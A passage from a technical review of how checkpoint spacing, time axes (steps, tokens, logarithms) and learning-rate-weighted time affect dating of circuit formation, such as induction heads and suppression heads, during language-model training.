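They may also differ for reasons unrelated to spacing. The dense run has its own random seed and lasts 10,000 steps instead of 143,000. It uses a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If that schedule spans only the 10,000 steps and ends near zero, the learning rate has already dropped by about a fifth at step 2,850. Over 143,000 steps, it would still be within 1 per cent of its peak. Dahiya and Blondin compared the dense run's loss with that of the released model trained on the deduplicated Pile. The losses differ by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The gap at step 1,000 means that the probability of the correct token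 was about a third higher in one run than in the other, so the runs were in clearly different states shortly before the dip.

With checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, the dense run's closest checkpoint to its accuracy floor would have been step 3,000, only 150 steps away. Unless accuracy recovered very steeply, that checkpoint would also have had the lowest recorded accuracy. In the released model, the lowest was at step 2,000, so the two floors probably came at different times. Measuring the dense run only at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would show the effect of the coarser schedule without a second run.

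The timing of the dense run's floor may also be off by more than 50 steps. The released model's floor accuracy of 32 per cent comes from 300 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some of this error, but several neighbouring checkpoints near the bottom of a dip may still be too close to rank. The spacing also widens from 50 to 200 steps at step 3,000, just after the floor, so part of the recovery falls in the coarser stretch unless it took less than 150 steps. The paper does not report when this run recovered.

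### Copying before suppression

The dense run does provide a sequence for two groups of heads. The copying set contains 12 heads that push the model towards the repeated name at the floor. The suppressing set contains 15 heads that push the model away from this name at the last checkpoint. At a series of checkpoints, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each set's outputs with its outputs on a similar prompt with a different name at the first mention. A set had been doing harm if the replacement strengthened the model's preference for the right name over the other names, and helping if it weakened that preference.

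The copying set was first reliably harmful at step 1,800 and the suppressing set first reliably helpful at step 6,000, counting an effect as reliable when its 95 per cent interval excluded zero. Step 1,800 appears to be the earliest checkpoint in this test, so the harm may have started well before it. The step 6,000 date depends partly on the number of prompts, because using more prompts would narrow the intervals and could reveal the same effect at an earlier step.

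Even so, the dates are 4,200 steps apart, or about four times the gap between Pythia's checkpoints, so the coarser checkpoints could already show their order, and the finer ones confirm it. The released 160-million-parameter model shows the same order. The results are similar in two GPT-2 models from another project. At step 1,500, early processing of the repetition was already doing harm in both, while replacing the head that later becomes the main suppressor changed almost nothing.

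How the heads were chosen and where the dense run ends are better reasons for caution than checkpoint spacing. The researchers chose the copying heads at the floor and the suppressing heads at the end of training, so each set was certain to matter when it was chosen. This makes it easier to find copying early and suppression late. A head that suppressed the wrong name early and then stopped would not be in the suppressing set. In the dense run, the "end of training" is step 10,000, only 7 per cent of the way through the released run.

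The evidence that these particular heads do the copying is also weaker in the dense run. In one test, replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages improved the balance between the two names by 0.319, while doing the same to the best of 200 comparison sets of similar heads from the same layers improved it by 0.316. In the released model, the selected heads gave an improvement of 1.092 and the best comparison set gave 0.056.

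The original question, whether the suppressing head switches on before accuracy recovers, is still open. Step 6,000 is the date for the combined effect of 15 heads, whereas the jump in the released model was in one head's attention, so that date can't settle the question. The dense checkpoints are public, so someone could find the equivalent head in that run and track both its attention and accuracy from step 2,000. It may be a different head, as it was in the two GPT-2 runs.

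The best evidence that suppression helps recovery doesn't depend on which change came first. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the fully trained head's weights into the released model at step 2,000, accuracy rose from 32 to 69 per cent. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised it only to 36 per cent. The head's later learning is therefore enough to correct much of the error.

### "Sharp" and "gradual" at ten checkpoints

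*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares the 1-billion-parameter Pythia with OLMo 1B and OLMoE at ten checkpoints each, spaced roughly logarithmically. At each checkpoint, it counts first-token heads, which are attention heads whose attention to the first token of a text is at least 30 times a baseline for other positions.

In OLMo, the share of such heads rises from 7.4 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 per cent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the comparison. The paper calls this a sharp phase transition and describes the rises in Pythia and OLMoE as gradual. The table gives the average steepness over selected stretches of training. (The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up the paper's counts for each layer, and the first OLMoE stretch contains another checkpoint.)

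| Model | Stretch, in billions of tokens | Rise in percentage points | Points per doubling of tokens | Points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 to 21 | 19 | 11 | 1.28 |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 63 | 54 | 0.43 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 39 | 16 | 0.46 |
| OLMoE | 419 to 838 | 19 | 19 | 0.05 |

OLMo's rise is by far the steepest per doubling, and differences in checkpoint spacing can't explain this. Heads in this class hardly ever leave it, so a jump between two consecutive checkpoints can't be much larger than the total rise between them. That rise is never more than 19 points in Pythia or about 32 in OLMoE, so a jump of 63 points would have shown up in either.

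Per billion tokens, though, the "gradual" rise in Pythia is three times as steep as the "sharp" one in OLMo. The OLMo rise falls between two checkpoints that are 70,000 steps and 147 billion tokens apart, about half the tokens in Pythia's entire training. The change may have taken that whole interval or almost none of it. The rises in the other two models could equally have come in bursts, with many new heads forming at some point between one checkpoint and the next and little change the rest of the time.

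The gap also hides how the change spread through the network. OLMo has first-token heads in three of its 16 layers at 117 billion tokens and in 14 at 264 billion. The layers may have changed together, or one after another in smaller steps. The threshold could also make the change look more abrupt than it was. If many heads shifted their attention slowly and at the same pace, they would all pass the factor-of-30 threshold at about the same time, and the count would jump even though no head had changed abruptly.

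The evidence still supports the claim that OLMo's rise is more concentrated on a logarithmic axis, but we don't know whether the rise is abrupt in any other sense. The chosen checkpoints, such as steps 56,000 and 126,000, appear to come from a denser series, and the original OLMo release had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. If the intermediate checkpoints from this run are available, measuring a dozen more would give a much better estimate of the rise's width.

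The paper's other conclusion about timing is better supported. It reports that in OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads form after 10 to 20 times fewer tokens than it takes for first-token heads to make up half of all heads. In OLMo, the third induction head appears between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and first-token heads pass 50 per cent between 117 and 264 billion, so the ratio is between 5 and 26. In OLMoE, the ratio is at least 5 and has no upper limit because the induction heads are already present at the first checkpoint. The two events clearly happen at different times, though the comparison is between a few heads forming and half of all heads converting. Some first-token heads are also present at OLMoE's first checkpoint, so it is unknown which kind began to form first.

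### One more checkpoint of Pythia

The same paper contains a small accidental test of finer spacing. Its main comparison for Pythia has no checkpoints between step 512 (about 1 billion tokens) and step 3,000 (about 6 billion). The paper's test for induction heads requires 50 times the baseline attention. No head passes at step 512 and several pass at step 3,000, so the paper dates the appearance of induction heads to about 6 billion tokens.

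In a separate check on background noise, the paper also measured the network at step 1,000, where the strongest head already scores 125 times the baseline. The first induction head must therefore have passed the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000. This one additional checkpoint lowers the upper limit by a factor of three, to 2.1 billion tokens.

This affects a claimed early warning. For Pythia's strongest induction head, the paper tracks a version of effective rank computed from the squared singular values of the head's outputs. This rank jumps from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. The head's induction score is still 4 at 1.07 billion tokens and reaches 172 at 6.3 billion. The paper reports a lead of about a factor of 12, which is 6.3 divided by 0.54.

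Both changes happened between checkpoints, so the true factor could be anything from 2 to 47. The range narrows to between 2 and 16 if the head that scores 125 at step 1,000 is the same one, but the noise check doesn't identify the head. In either case the rank rose first, because it was already high at a checkpoint where the induction score was still low.

### A transition shorter than the gap

A schedule that suits one dataset can fail on another, even for the same kind of network. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) studied networks learning sparse parity, a version of the parity task in which only a few bits of a longer string count. During training, one direction in a hidden layer goes "dead", meaning that movement along it stops affecting the output. Over 240,000 steps, the smallest singular value of the layer's activations fell by about seven orders of magnitude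 in the median of 30 runs. A measure based on gradients along the same direction fell by about fourteen orders of magnitude.

This agrees with their theory, which predicts that the gradient measure falls as the square of the singular value. They also fitted the course of the descent and found a slope of 2.06 ± 0.20 in four of five runs; the predicted value is 2. Such a fit needs several checkpoints during the descent. They report that when there are more examples relative to the number of dimensions, the whole event becomes shorter than the interval between checkpoints.

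The checkpoints on either side would still show how far each measure fell, and a drop of fourteen orders of magnitude in one and seven in the other might suggest that one scales as the square of the other. But they couldn't show whether the two measures followed that relation on the way down, or which began to fall first. More informative data can thus make a transition harder to study at a fixed save interval. The evidence comes from a small network on an artificial task, so it is weak evidence of how much language-model transitions would shrink.

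### Thinning the same run

In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) carried out the clean test on a method that depends on checkpoint spacing by design. The method subtracts each checkpoint's weights from those of the next, giving one vector of changes per gap. A singular value decomposition of these vectors then finds directions in which many weights moved together. Honarvar calls these directions modes and ranks them by their effect on the network's output.

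The test used five small one-layer transformers trained on an induction task for 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps. Honarvar then kept only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint and repeated the analysis. Overlap here means the average squared cosine of the angles between two sets of five leading directions. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

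| Gap in steps | Modes needed for 90% of the effect | Fit using five modes (R²) | Overlap of weight directions with the 100-step analysis | Overlap of their effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.979 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 2.2 | 0.989 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 0.998 | 0.743 | 0.595 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | above 0.9999 | 0.527 | 0.431 |

At every checkpoint spacing, two to four modes account for most of the effect. But the leading directions found with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have an overlap of only about 0.5 with those found at 100 steps. In similar runs, the weight changes spanned about 50 dimensions, and two random sets of five directions in such a space would have an overlap of about 0.1. The coarse analysis therefore detects something real, but its individual modes reflect the checkpoint schedule as well as the network, so they can't be interpreted as properties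 of the network alone.

This would not be visible in the coarse analysis. Its fit is nearly perfect, and better than that of the finest analysis, because R² measures only how well five modes reproduce the combined effect of all the modes found at the same spacing, and fewer, longer gaps leave less detail to reproduce.

Honarvar concludes that the small number of modes nearly stabilises as the spacing gets finer. The table only partly supports this, because the largest change comes with the last refinement. The number rises by 0.2 when the gap shrinks from 500 steps to 200, and by 0.8 when it shrinks from 200 to 100. Honarvar did not attempt to analyse every step, which would need 100,000 weight changes per run.

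The test also can't separate two possible causes of the falling overlap. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effect during the gaps that begin at five fixed steps. These gaps cover 500 steps in the finest analysis and 5,000 in the coarsest. Some of the fall may therefore come from ranking the modes over longer gaps, and some from finding different modes.

In a language model, even the number of modes needed to explain most of the change depends on the checkpoint schedule, so it is not a property of the network itself. When Honarvar analysed the 70-million-parameter Pythia with 101 of its released checkpoints instead of 51, the number of modes needed for 90 per cent of the effect rose from 13 to 21. As a share of the available modes, it fell slightly, from 26 to 21 per cent. In both analyses, a minority of the modes carried most of the change.

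### Which conclusions held up

The dip in name choice reappeared in the densely saved run, and harmful copying again came before reliable suppression. In Pythia, the effective rank still rose before the strongest induction head formed. Each of these findings is either that a large change happened or that one change came before another, with at least one checkpoint between them.

Findings that depended on the width or position of a single gap between checkpoints held up less well. The extra checkpoint changed the estimated time of the first induction head in Pythia from about 6 billion tokens to at most 2.1 billion, and it may have cut the greatest possible lead of the effective rank to a third of its earlier value. Removing checkpoints changed the leading directions of weight movement, and doubling the number of checkpoints changed the number of leading directions in a language model. The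 floor at step 2,000 fits in neither group because the only run with denser checkpoints used a different network.

Nobody has yet reported finer measurements for the two most interesting cases, the order of suppression and recovery in the name task and the width of OLMo's jump. The checkpoints needed to measure the name task more finely already exist.

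## Counting time in steps, tokens or their logarithm

Researchers can plot the same measurements against steps, tokens or the logarithm of either, and some detectors will place a transition at a different point in training on each axis. Within one run, changing the axis preserves the order in which two signals pass a fixed level, but it can change how far apart their transitions seem and whether their timings count as agreeing. It can also create a lag between signals that the same detector would place at the same step on another axis.

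### Order within one run

Suppose signal A passes its level at step 4,200 and signal B passes its own at step 4,500. With a million tokens in each batch, these times are 4.2 billion and 4.5 billion tokens. In base-10 logarithms of the step, they are 3.623 and 3.653. A comes first on all three scales, and would on any scale that gives later steps larger values.

Changing the time axis also preserves ties and doesn't affect which checkpoints have a signal's highest and lowest values. It does change interpolated dates. If a score rises from 0.2 at step 1,000 to 0.7 at step 2,000, linear interpolation puts its crossing of 0.5 at step 1,600, but interpolation on a logarithmic axis puts it at step 1,516. The order of two interpolated crossings stays the same if the researcher interpolates both signals on the same axis.

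But when transition times are averaged over several runs, the choice of axis can change which of two transitions seems to come first. Suppose A happens at step 1,000 in one run and step 9,000 in another, while B happens at steps 3,000 and 6,000. The average step is 5,000 for A and 4,500 for B, so B seems to come first. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3,000 for A and 4,243 for B, so A seems to come first. Counting the runs in which A came first gives one out of two on any axis.

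### Lags and tolerances

Changes at steps 500 and 1,000 are as far apart in steps as changes at steps 50,000 and 50,500. On a logarithmic axis, the early pair is much farther apart, because the step count doubles between the early changes but rises by only 1 per cent between the late ones.

The choice of time axis matters when a study counts two dates as agreeing if they fall within some tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 1,000 steps, changes at steps 500 and 1,000 agree, but changes at steps 50,000 and 54,000 don't. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the first pair disagrees and the second agrees. A study that compares many pairs of dates could therefore report more or less agreement depending on which type of tolerance it uses.

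### Steepest points

A shape-based date can move even when the signal and the checkpoints stay the same. One common rule dates a transition to the point where the curve is steepest. If y(t) is the signal at step t and φ(t) is the new time axis, the slope on that axis is y′(t)/φ′(t). For φ(t) = ln t, φ′(t) is 1/t, so the slope becomes

dy/d(ln t) = t · y′(t).

The factor t grows throughout training, so the logarithmic axis exaggerates late slopes compared with early ones. To see how much this moves the date, take a logistic curve with midpoint m and width parameter w:

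y(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/w)).

On a linear axis, it is steepest at m. On a logarithmic axis, the steepest point is where t · y′(t) is largest, so its derivative there is zero:

y′(t) + t · y″(t) = 0, or −y″(t)/y′(t) = 1/t.

For the logistic curve, −y″/y′ equals (1/w) tanh((t − m)/2w), which gives

tanh((t − m)/2w) = w/t.

The right-hand side is positive, so t is always later than m. For a narrow curve, tanh(x) is close to x, so the shift is about 2w²/m steps. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the shift.

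Now take two signals with the same midpoint, step 1,000, and different widths.

| Width parameter w | Steps from 10% to 90% of the rise | Half-height | Steepest point, linear axis | Steepest point, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 220 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,005 |
| 400 | 1,758 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,262 |

The two dates coincide on the linear axis, but on the logarithmic axis the broad signal lags the narrow one by 257 steps, or 26 per cent. The choice of axis alone causes this lag. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't remove it, because the curves in this example are already continuous.

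The choice of axis can even reverse the order of the two signals. If the broad signal's midpoint is step 900, it leads the narrow signal by 100 steps on the linear axis. On the logarithmic axis, the broad signal is steepest at about step 1,182, so it follows the narrow signal by about 177 steps. A detector that dates each signal to half its final height would give steps 900 and 1,000 on both axes.

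Some curves are symmetric on a logarithmic time axis, so the linear axis isn't automatically the right one. An example is y = t²/(t² + m²), which rises from 10 to 90 per cent as t increases ninefold. Its steepest point is at t = m on a logarithmic axis but at t = 0.58m on a linear one. A researcher who dates a transition by its steepest point needs a reason to prefer one axis, or should report the date on both.

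### Bends

Rules that detect a bend in the curve have the same problem. A signal that rises by the same amount at every step of a 10,000-step run is a straight line on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, half of its rise falls in the last 7.5 per cent of the plot, so the curve looks flat for most of the plot and then turns upwards. Fitting two straight segments would put a bend there. A signal that rises by the same amount with every doubling of the step is straight on the logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it appears to rise steeply at first and then level off.

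A logarithmic axis also needs a rule for step 0, the untrained network, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers can either drop that point or plot ln(t + 1). Adding 1 has almost no effect at step 1,000 but a large one over the first few steps. It also changes the curve's shape differently depending on whether t counts steps or tokens, since one token is a far smaller addition than one step.

### When steps and tokens differ

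If every batch in a run has the same number of tokens, converting steps to tokens multiplies them by a constant. A transition dated from the shape of a curve then falls at the same point in training in either unit, provided both axes are linear or both are logarithmic. The two units give different results when the batch size varies, either between runs or during one.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), a study of learning-rate warmup, trains models with 100 million weights for 128,000 steps at batch sizes of 65,536, 131,072 or 262,144 tokens per step. At step 10,000, the models have seen 0.66, 1.3 and 2.6 billion tokens. If a transition happened at the same step in all three, its timing in tokens would differ by up to a factor of four, and vice versa.

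The batch size can also grow during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compares this method, called batch size warmup, with a run that kept the small initial batch. The run with growing batches took 43 per cent fewer steps and reached a slightly lower final loss (by 0.0053). If both runs used the same number of tokens, its average step covered about 1.75 times as many tokens as a step in the other run.

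Suppose a run uses a million tokens per step up to step 10,000 and two million after that. The order of level crossings is the same on both axes, because tokens increase with steps. But a lag of 1,000 steps is a billion tokens before the switch and two billion after it. A signal that improves steadily per token will improve twice as fast per step after the switch, so a detector that fits straight segments to a plot against steps will find a bend where the batch size changed. Plotting the signal against tokens removes the bend. If the signal improves steadily per step, the plot against tokens has the false bend.

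Some evidence suggests that neither steps nor tokens fully measure progress. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by repeatedly refining a corrupted sequence. It finds that a model of a given size needs both a minimum number of steps and a minimum batch size to reach a target loss, even with a tuned learning rate. There would be no minimum batch size if only steps mattered, and a large enough batch could make up for any shortage of steps if only tokens mattered. The result covers only the overall loss, within the range studied, so it may not apply to individual transitions.

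### A law for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how batch size affects the timing of a transition. Their main model is a two-layer transformer with 50 million weights. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million weights, and added six released Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained each of their own models on 1 billion tokens, so those with larger batches took fewer steps. In the main model, they varied the batch from 4 to 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, and then varied the passage length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with 16 passages in each batch. Induction heads didn't form when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, and excluding those models left 35.

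They dated the heads by the first bend in the prefix-matching curve. This is a shape-based date, so it can depend on whether the fit uses a linear or a logarithmic axis, which their description of the procedure doesn't specify. Their law, fitted to the logarithms of these dates, gives the number of steps U for a batch of B passages of C tokens:

U = exp(13.26) / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Each step covers BC tokens, so the date in tokens is

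N = UBC = exp(13.26) × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

B and C have negative exponents in the formula for steps and positive ones in the formula for tokens, so with larger batches, induction heads form earlier in steps but later in tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 16 to 512 lowers the predicted formation time from about 2,800 steps to 780, a factor of 3.6, but raises it from about 46 million tokens to 407 million, a factor of 8.9.

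Aoyama and colleagues use the reversal to rule out the possibility that the shift in steps is an artefact of counting in steps. If the heads always formed after a fixed number of tokens, their formation times would line up on a token axis, but they don't line up on either axis.

The law fits well, but its reported correlation of 0.986 overstates the fit. It compares predicted and observed dates in tokens, and both contain the factor BC, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million tokens. This shared factor would produce some correlation even if the law predicted the number of steps poorly. A better test is to fit the law to four-fifths of the models and predict the number of steps for the rest. In five such tests, the law explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the date.

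### How precise the dates are

The 30 checkpoints of each run limit how well anyone can test the law's details. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more random seeds. The table shows the three that differ only in batch size. (The published averages appear to be base-10 logarithms of the step, and the table converts them.)

| Batch size | Predicted by the law | Average of three seeds | Checkpoints on either side of the average, in steps |
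|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,800 steps, 46M tokens | 3,200 steps, 53M tokens | 3,052 and 3,662 |
| 128 | 1,300 steps, 170M tokens | 970 steps, 127M tokens | 763 and 1,526 |
| 512 | 780 steps, 407M tokens | 810 steps, 426M tokens | 763 and 954 |

On these averages, the effect of batch size fades quickly as batches grow. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cuts the number of steps before the transition by a factor of 3.3, but increasing it from 128 to 512 cuts the number by only 16 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues also find little change in timing above a batch size of 128. They suggest that averaging over more passages gives a better estimate of which way to move the weights, but stops helping once the estimate is good enough. If so, a single power law can't fit the whole range. The timing would be closer to a fixed number of tokens for small batches and to a fixed number of steps for large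 ones.

The checkpoints are too sparse to establish this from the dates alone. The average for a batch of 128 falls between checkpoints at 100 million and 200 million tokens, so the step number doubles across the gap. If the true dates could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints, the exponent for batch size could be anything from 0.33 to 0.75 between 16 and 128, and from −0.16 to 0.5 between 128 and 512. A constant exponent of 0.37 fits both ranges. (A fitted bend uses points on both sides and can even fall outside the gap where the change happened, so these ranges are only a rough guide.)

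For a batch of 128, the standard deviation between seeds is only about 5 per cent, but all three seeds share the same checkpoints, so they share whatever error the wide gap between checkpoints introduces. Above about half a million tokens per step, the law depends on the six Pythia models, which all have the same batch and context size. Around the predicted time of the transition, each of their checkpoints comes at twice the step number of the one before.

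The learning rate may also contribute to the effect. Aoyama and colleagues trained every model with the same peak learning rate, followed by a cosine decay over the whole billion tokens. With a batch size of 16, the heads formed about 5 per cent of the way through training, when the rate was close to its peak. With a batch size of 512, they formed more than 40 per cent of the way through, when the rate had fallen by over a third if the schedule ended near zero.

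### Token-weighted updates

Aoyama and colleagues rearrange their law into a new unit of training time, which they call token-weighted updates:

token-weighted updates = U × B^0.37 × C^0.62.

Under the law, induction heads form after about 574,000 of these units, whatever the batch and context size. The unit would be a step if both exponents were 0 and a token if both were 1. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the exponents are 0.29 to 0.45 for batch size and 0.47 to 0.76 for context size, which exclude both 0 and 1. With 1,024-token passages, one step counts as 205 units at a batch size of 16 and 739 at a batch size of 512, so 32 times as many tokens count as only 3.6 times as many units.

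The unit is useful for comparing runs. Within a run with constant batch and context size, it only rescales the steps, so it can't change how two detectors compare. For a run with growing batches, one could sum B^0.37 × C^0.62 over the steps, but Aoyama and colleagues didn't test such runs.

The exponents also depend on the detector. Besides prefix matching, Aoyama and colleagues measured how often the model correctly continues a repeated random sequence. For this accuracy, the exponents are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size. A unit calibrated to line up the formation of the heads would therefore not line up the improvement in accuracy.

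The two fits also show that a lag between detectors can seem to shrink or grow depending on the unit. These figures use the unrounded coefficients for passages of 1,024 tokens.

| Batch size | Lag of accuracy behind prefix matching, in steps | In tokens | Accuracy date divided by prefix-matching date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,300 | 103M | 3.2 |
| 128 | 1,300 | 175M | 2.0 |

The larger batch shortens the lag in steps and as a ratio, but lengthens it in tokens, so a claim that larger batches bring the two changes closer together would need to specify the unit. Accuracy comes second in every cell, which agrees with the order Aoyama and colleagues observed.

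### Context size

The effect of context size is less certain than that of batch size. The law predicts that induction heads form after fewer training steps when passages are longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove the opposite for a simplified two-layer transformer. Its input is a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one item, whose label the model has to give. Three parameters make up the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the third passes that label to the output.

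Muşat and colleagues date each parameter by when it first reaches 1/2. They prove that when the final item repeats the last one in the list, the output parameter always reaches 1/2 first, followed by the parameter that finds the label and then the one that attends to the preceding item. Because these dates are level crossings, their order is the same on any time axis. The time to reach 1/2 is roughly proportional to N for the output parameter and to N² for the other two. For long lists, doubling N therefore about quadruples the lag between the first and second parameters but only doubles the ratio of their dates.

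Both results may be right. In the simplified task, a longer list only adds items to search through. In ordinary text, a longer passage also contains more repeated word pairs to learn from and adds tokens to each step. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that these benefits level off in very long passages while the search keeps getting harder. In some of their runs with a batch of 128, the heads formed later when the context was largest, but they haven't shown that this explains the delay. Their law may apply only to shorter contexts.

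### Comparing model families by tokens

Model families differ in batch size, so researchers usually compare them by tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies how three models with about a billion weights each learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. It uses checkpoints selected for a noticeable change in either accuracy or the activations of a middle layer.

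| Model | Selected checkpoints, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM 1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia's accuracy rises from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. OLMo's first selected checkpoint comes about four-fifths of the way through that period on a logarithmic axis, and its accuracy has already improved by then, so we can't tell from these checkpoints whether OLMo began to learn agreement before or after Pythia did. BLOOM's accuracy jumps between consecutive selected checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, and the improvement could have come anywhere in that elevenfold range. Ranking the families by the first checkpoint at which each does well would therefore partly reflect differences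 in their checkpoint schedules.

Pythia and OLMo both have a selected checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, so a researcher can compare what they have learned by then. But equal token counts don't mean equal training, because models differ in their training data and their tokenizers can split the same passage into different numbers of tokens. BLOOM, for example, was trained on multilingual data. English makes up 35 per cent of the sample that Bayazit and colleagues drew to match its ten most common languages. At that share, 6 billion tokens would include only about 2 billion of English.

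Token counts can also contain rounding errors. Pythia's last checkpoint is at step 143,000, which is about 300 billion tokens at 2,097,152 tokens per step. The figure of 286 billion comes from rounding to 2 million tokens per step. This 5 per cent error hardly matters here, but it would matter when measuring a lag of a few per cent.

In their main analysis, Bayazit and colleagues avoid these problems by comparing each model only with itself. They used crosscoders, small auxiliary networks that describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. They trained each crosscoder on checkpoints from a single run, so that differences in tokenizer or data couldn't explain the results. They estimated how much each feature contributes to choosing the right verb at each of three checkpoints, and expressed the contributions as shares of their total. In Pythia and OLMo, features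 that respond to particular words or word fragments tend to matter earlier than features for broader grammatical categories. Researchers can compare this order across model families without converting training times.

The shares don't account for the distance between checkpoints. In Pythia, a feature for compound nouns, especially in scientific writing, has shares of 0, 1 and 0 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It matters at 4 billion, but it could have mattered most at 20 billion or 100 billion, because the last two checkpoints are a factor of 70 apart. Another feature, which detects the fragment "man", has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it nearly stopped mattering and then mattered again from some unknown point. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions can depend on the choice of checkpoints. Pythia has a released checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens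 between the last two, so adding a few of them to the crosscoder would narrow down when the first feature mattered most and when the second returned.

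## Learning-rate-weighted time and distance travelled by the weights

Training steps differ in how much they change the network. Early in warmup, the learning rate may be a hundredth of its peak, and in plain gradient descent the same gradient then moves the weights a hundredth as far. Counting tokens doesn't correct for this, because a batch has the same number of tokens whatever the learning rate. Two alternatives are to add up the learning rates used so far and to measure how far the weights have moved.

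### The sum of the learning rates

In plain gradient descent, step t changes the weights θ by

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇L(θₜ₋₁),

where ηₜ is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. If the learning rate is small, the gradient barely changes during a step, so two steps at half the rate take the weights almost exactly where one full step would. As the steps shrink, the weights approach a smooth path called gradient flow:

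dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ).

A step with learning rate ηₜ moves the weights along this path for a time ηₜ, so after t steps they have travelled for

τ(t) = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ.

This sum is learning-rate-weighted time. Some papers call it gradient-flow time or intrinsic time.

A network with a single weight θ and the loss ½hθ² shows when the approximation works. Each step at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh, while gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by exp(−ηh). If ηh is 0.01, 100 steps leave 36.6 per cent of the original θ, 200 steps at half the rate leave 36.7 per cent, and gradient flow leaves 36.8 per cent. If ηh is 1.5, one step overshoots to −0.5θ, two steps at half the rate give 0.06θ, and gradient flow gives 0.22θ, even though the summed learning rate is the same for all three.

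In the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the number of steps before each transition is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the transition's learning-rate-weighted time does not depend on the rate. Experiments have to test whether the same holds for a language model.

### Warmup and decay in a run like Pythia's

During a linear warmup of W steps to a peak rate η_max, the rate at step s is η_max·s/W. Adding these up gives

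τ(t) = η_max·t(t + 1)/(2W) ≈ η_max·t²/(2W).

Doubling the step therefore quadruples the learning-rate-weighted time. The whole warmup adds up to ½η_max·W, the same as W/2 steps at the peak rate.

Dividing the summed learning rate by the peak rate gives the number of steps at the peak rate that would produce the same total, or "peak-rate steps". If Pythia's warmup takes the first 1 per cent of its 143,000 steps, or 1,430 steps, then step 512 comes after 92 peak-rate steps and step 1,000 after 350. Step 1,000 is therefore 3.8 times as far into training as step 512 in learning-rate-weighted time, but only 1.95 times as far in steps.

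After warmup, suppose the rate follows a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak, a common choice. At step t of a run of T steps it is

η(t) = η_max[0.55 + 0.45 cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))].

| Gap between checkpoints | Relative gap in steps | Gap in peak-rate steps | Relative gap in learning-rate-weighted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 to 1,000 | 95% | 258 | 281% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 100% | 935 | 267% |
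| 10,000 to 11,000 | 10% | 991 | 11% |
| 100,000 to 101,000 | 1.0% | 286 | 0.40% |
| 142,000 to 143,000 | 0.70% | 100 | 0.13% |

In learning-rate-weighted time, the early checkpoints are even sparser than in steps, and the late ones are closer together. The run covers half of this time by about step 42,500 and 91 per cent by step 100,000. The window from step 480 to step 1,430, one of the published estimates for induction heads, spans a factor of 3 in steps and almost 9 in learning-rate-weighted time.

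The sum always increases while the learning rate is positive, so it preserves the order in which signals cross given levels, but it can shift dates based on a curve's shape, such as its steepest point. The slope of a signal y on this axis is y′(t)/η(t), so changes look steeper when the learning rate is low. For example, a logistic curve might have its midpoint at step 1,000, during warmup, and take about 880 steps to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Its steepest point is then at step 1,000 on a linear step axis, about step 1,075 on a logarithmic one and about step 911 in learning-rate-weighted time.

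Taking the logarithm of learning-rate-weighted time puts the steepest point back at step 1,075. During warmup, the logarithm of t² is twice the logarithm of t, so the new axis is the logarithmic step axis stretched by a factor of two. On logarithmic plots, switching to learning-rate-weighted time therefore matters mainly around the end of warmup and during decay.

### Evidence from loss curves

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, tested whether language models with equal learning-rate sums have equal losses. The losses matched closely in runs with a constant rate after warmup. These runs used rates from 0.0003 to 0.0036 over 14,400 steps, and a single power law in the learning-rate sum fitted all their loss curves with an R² of 0.9976.

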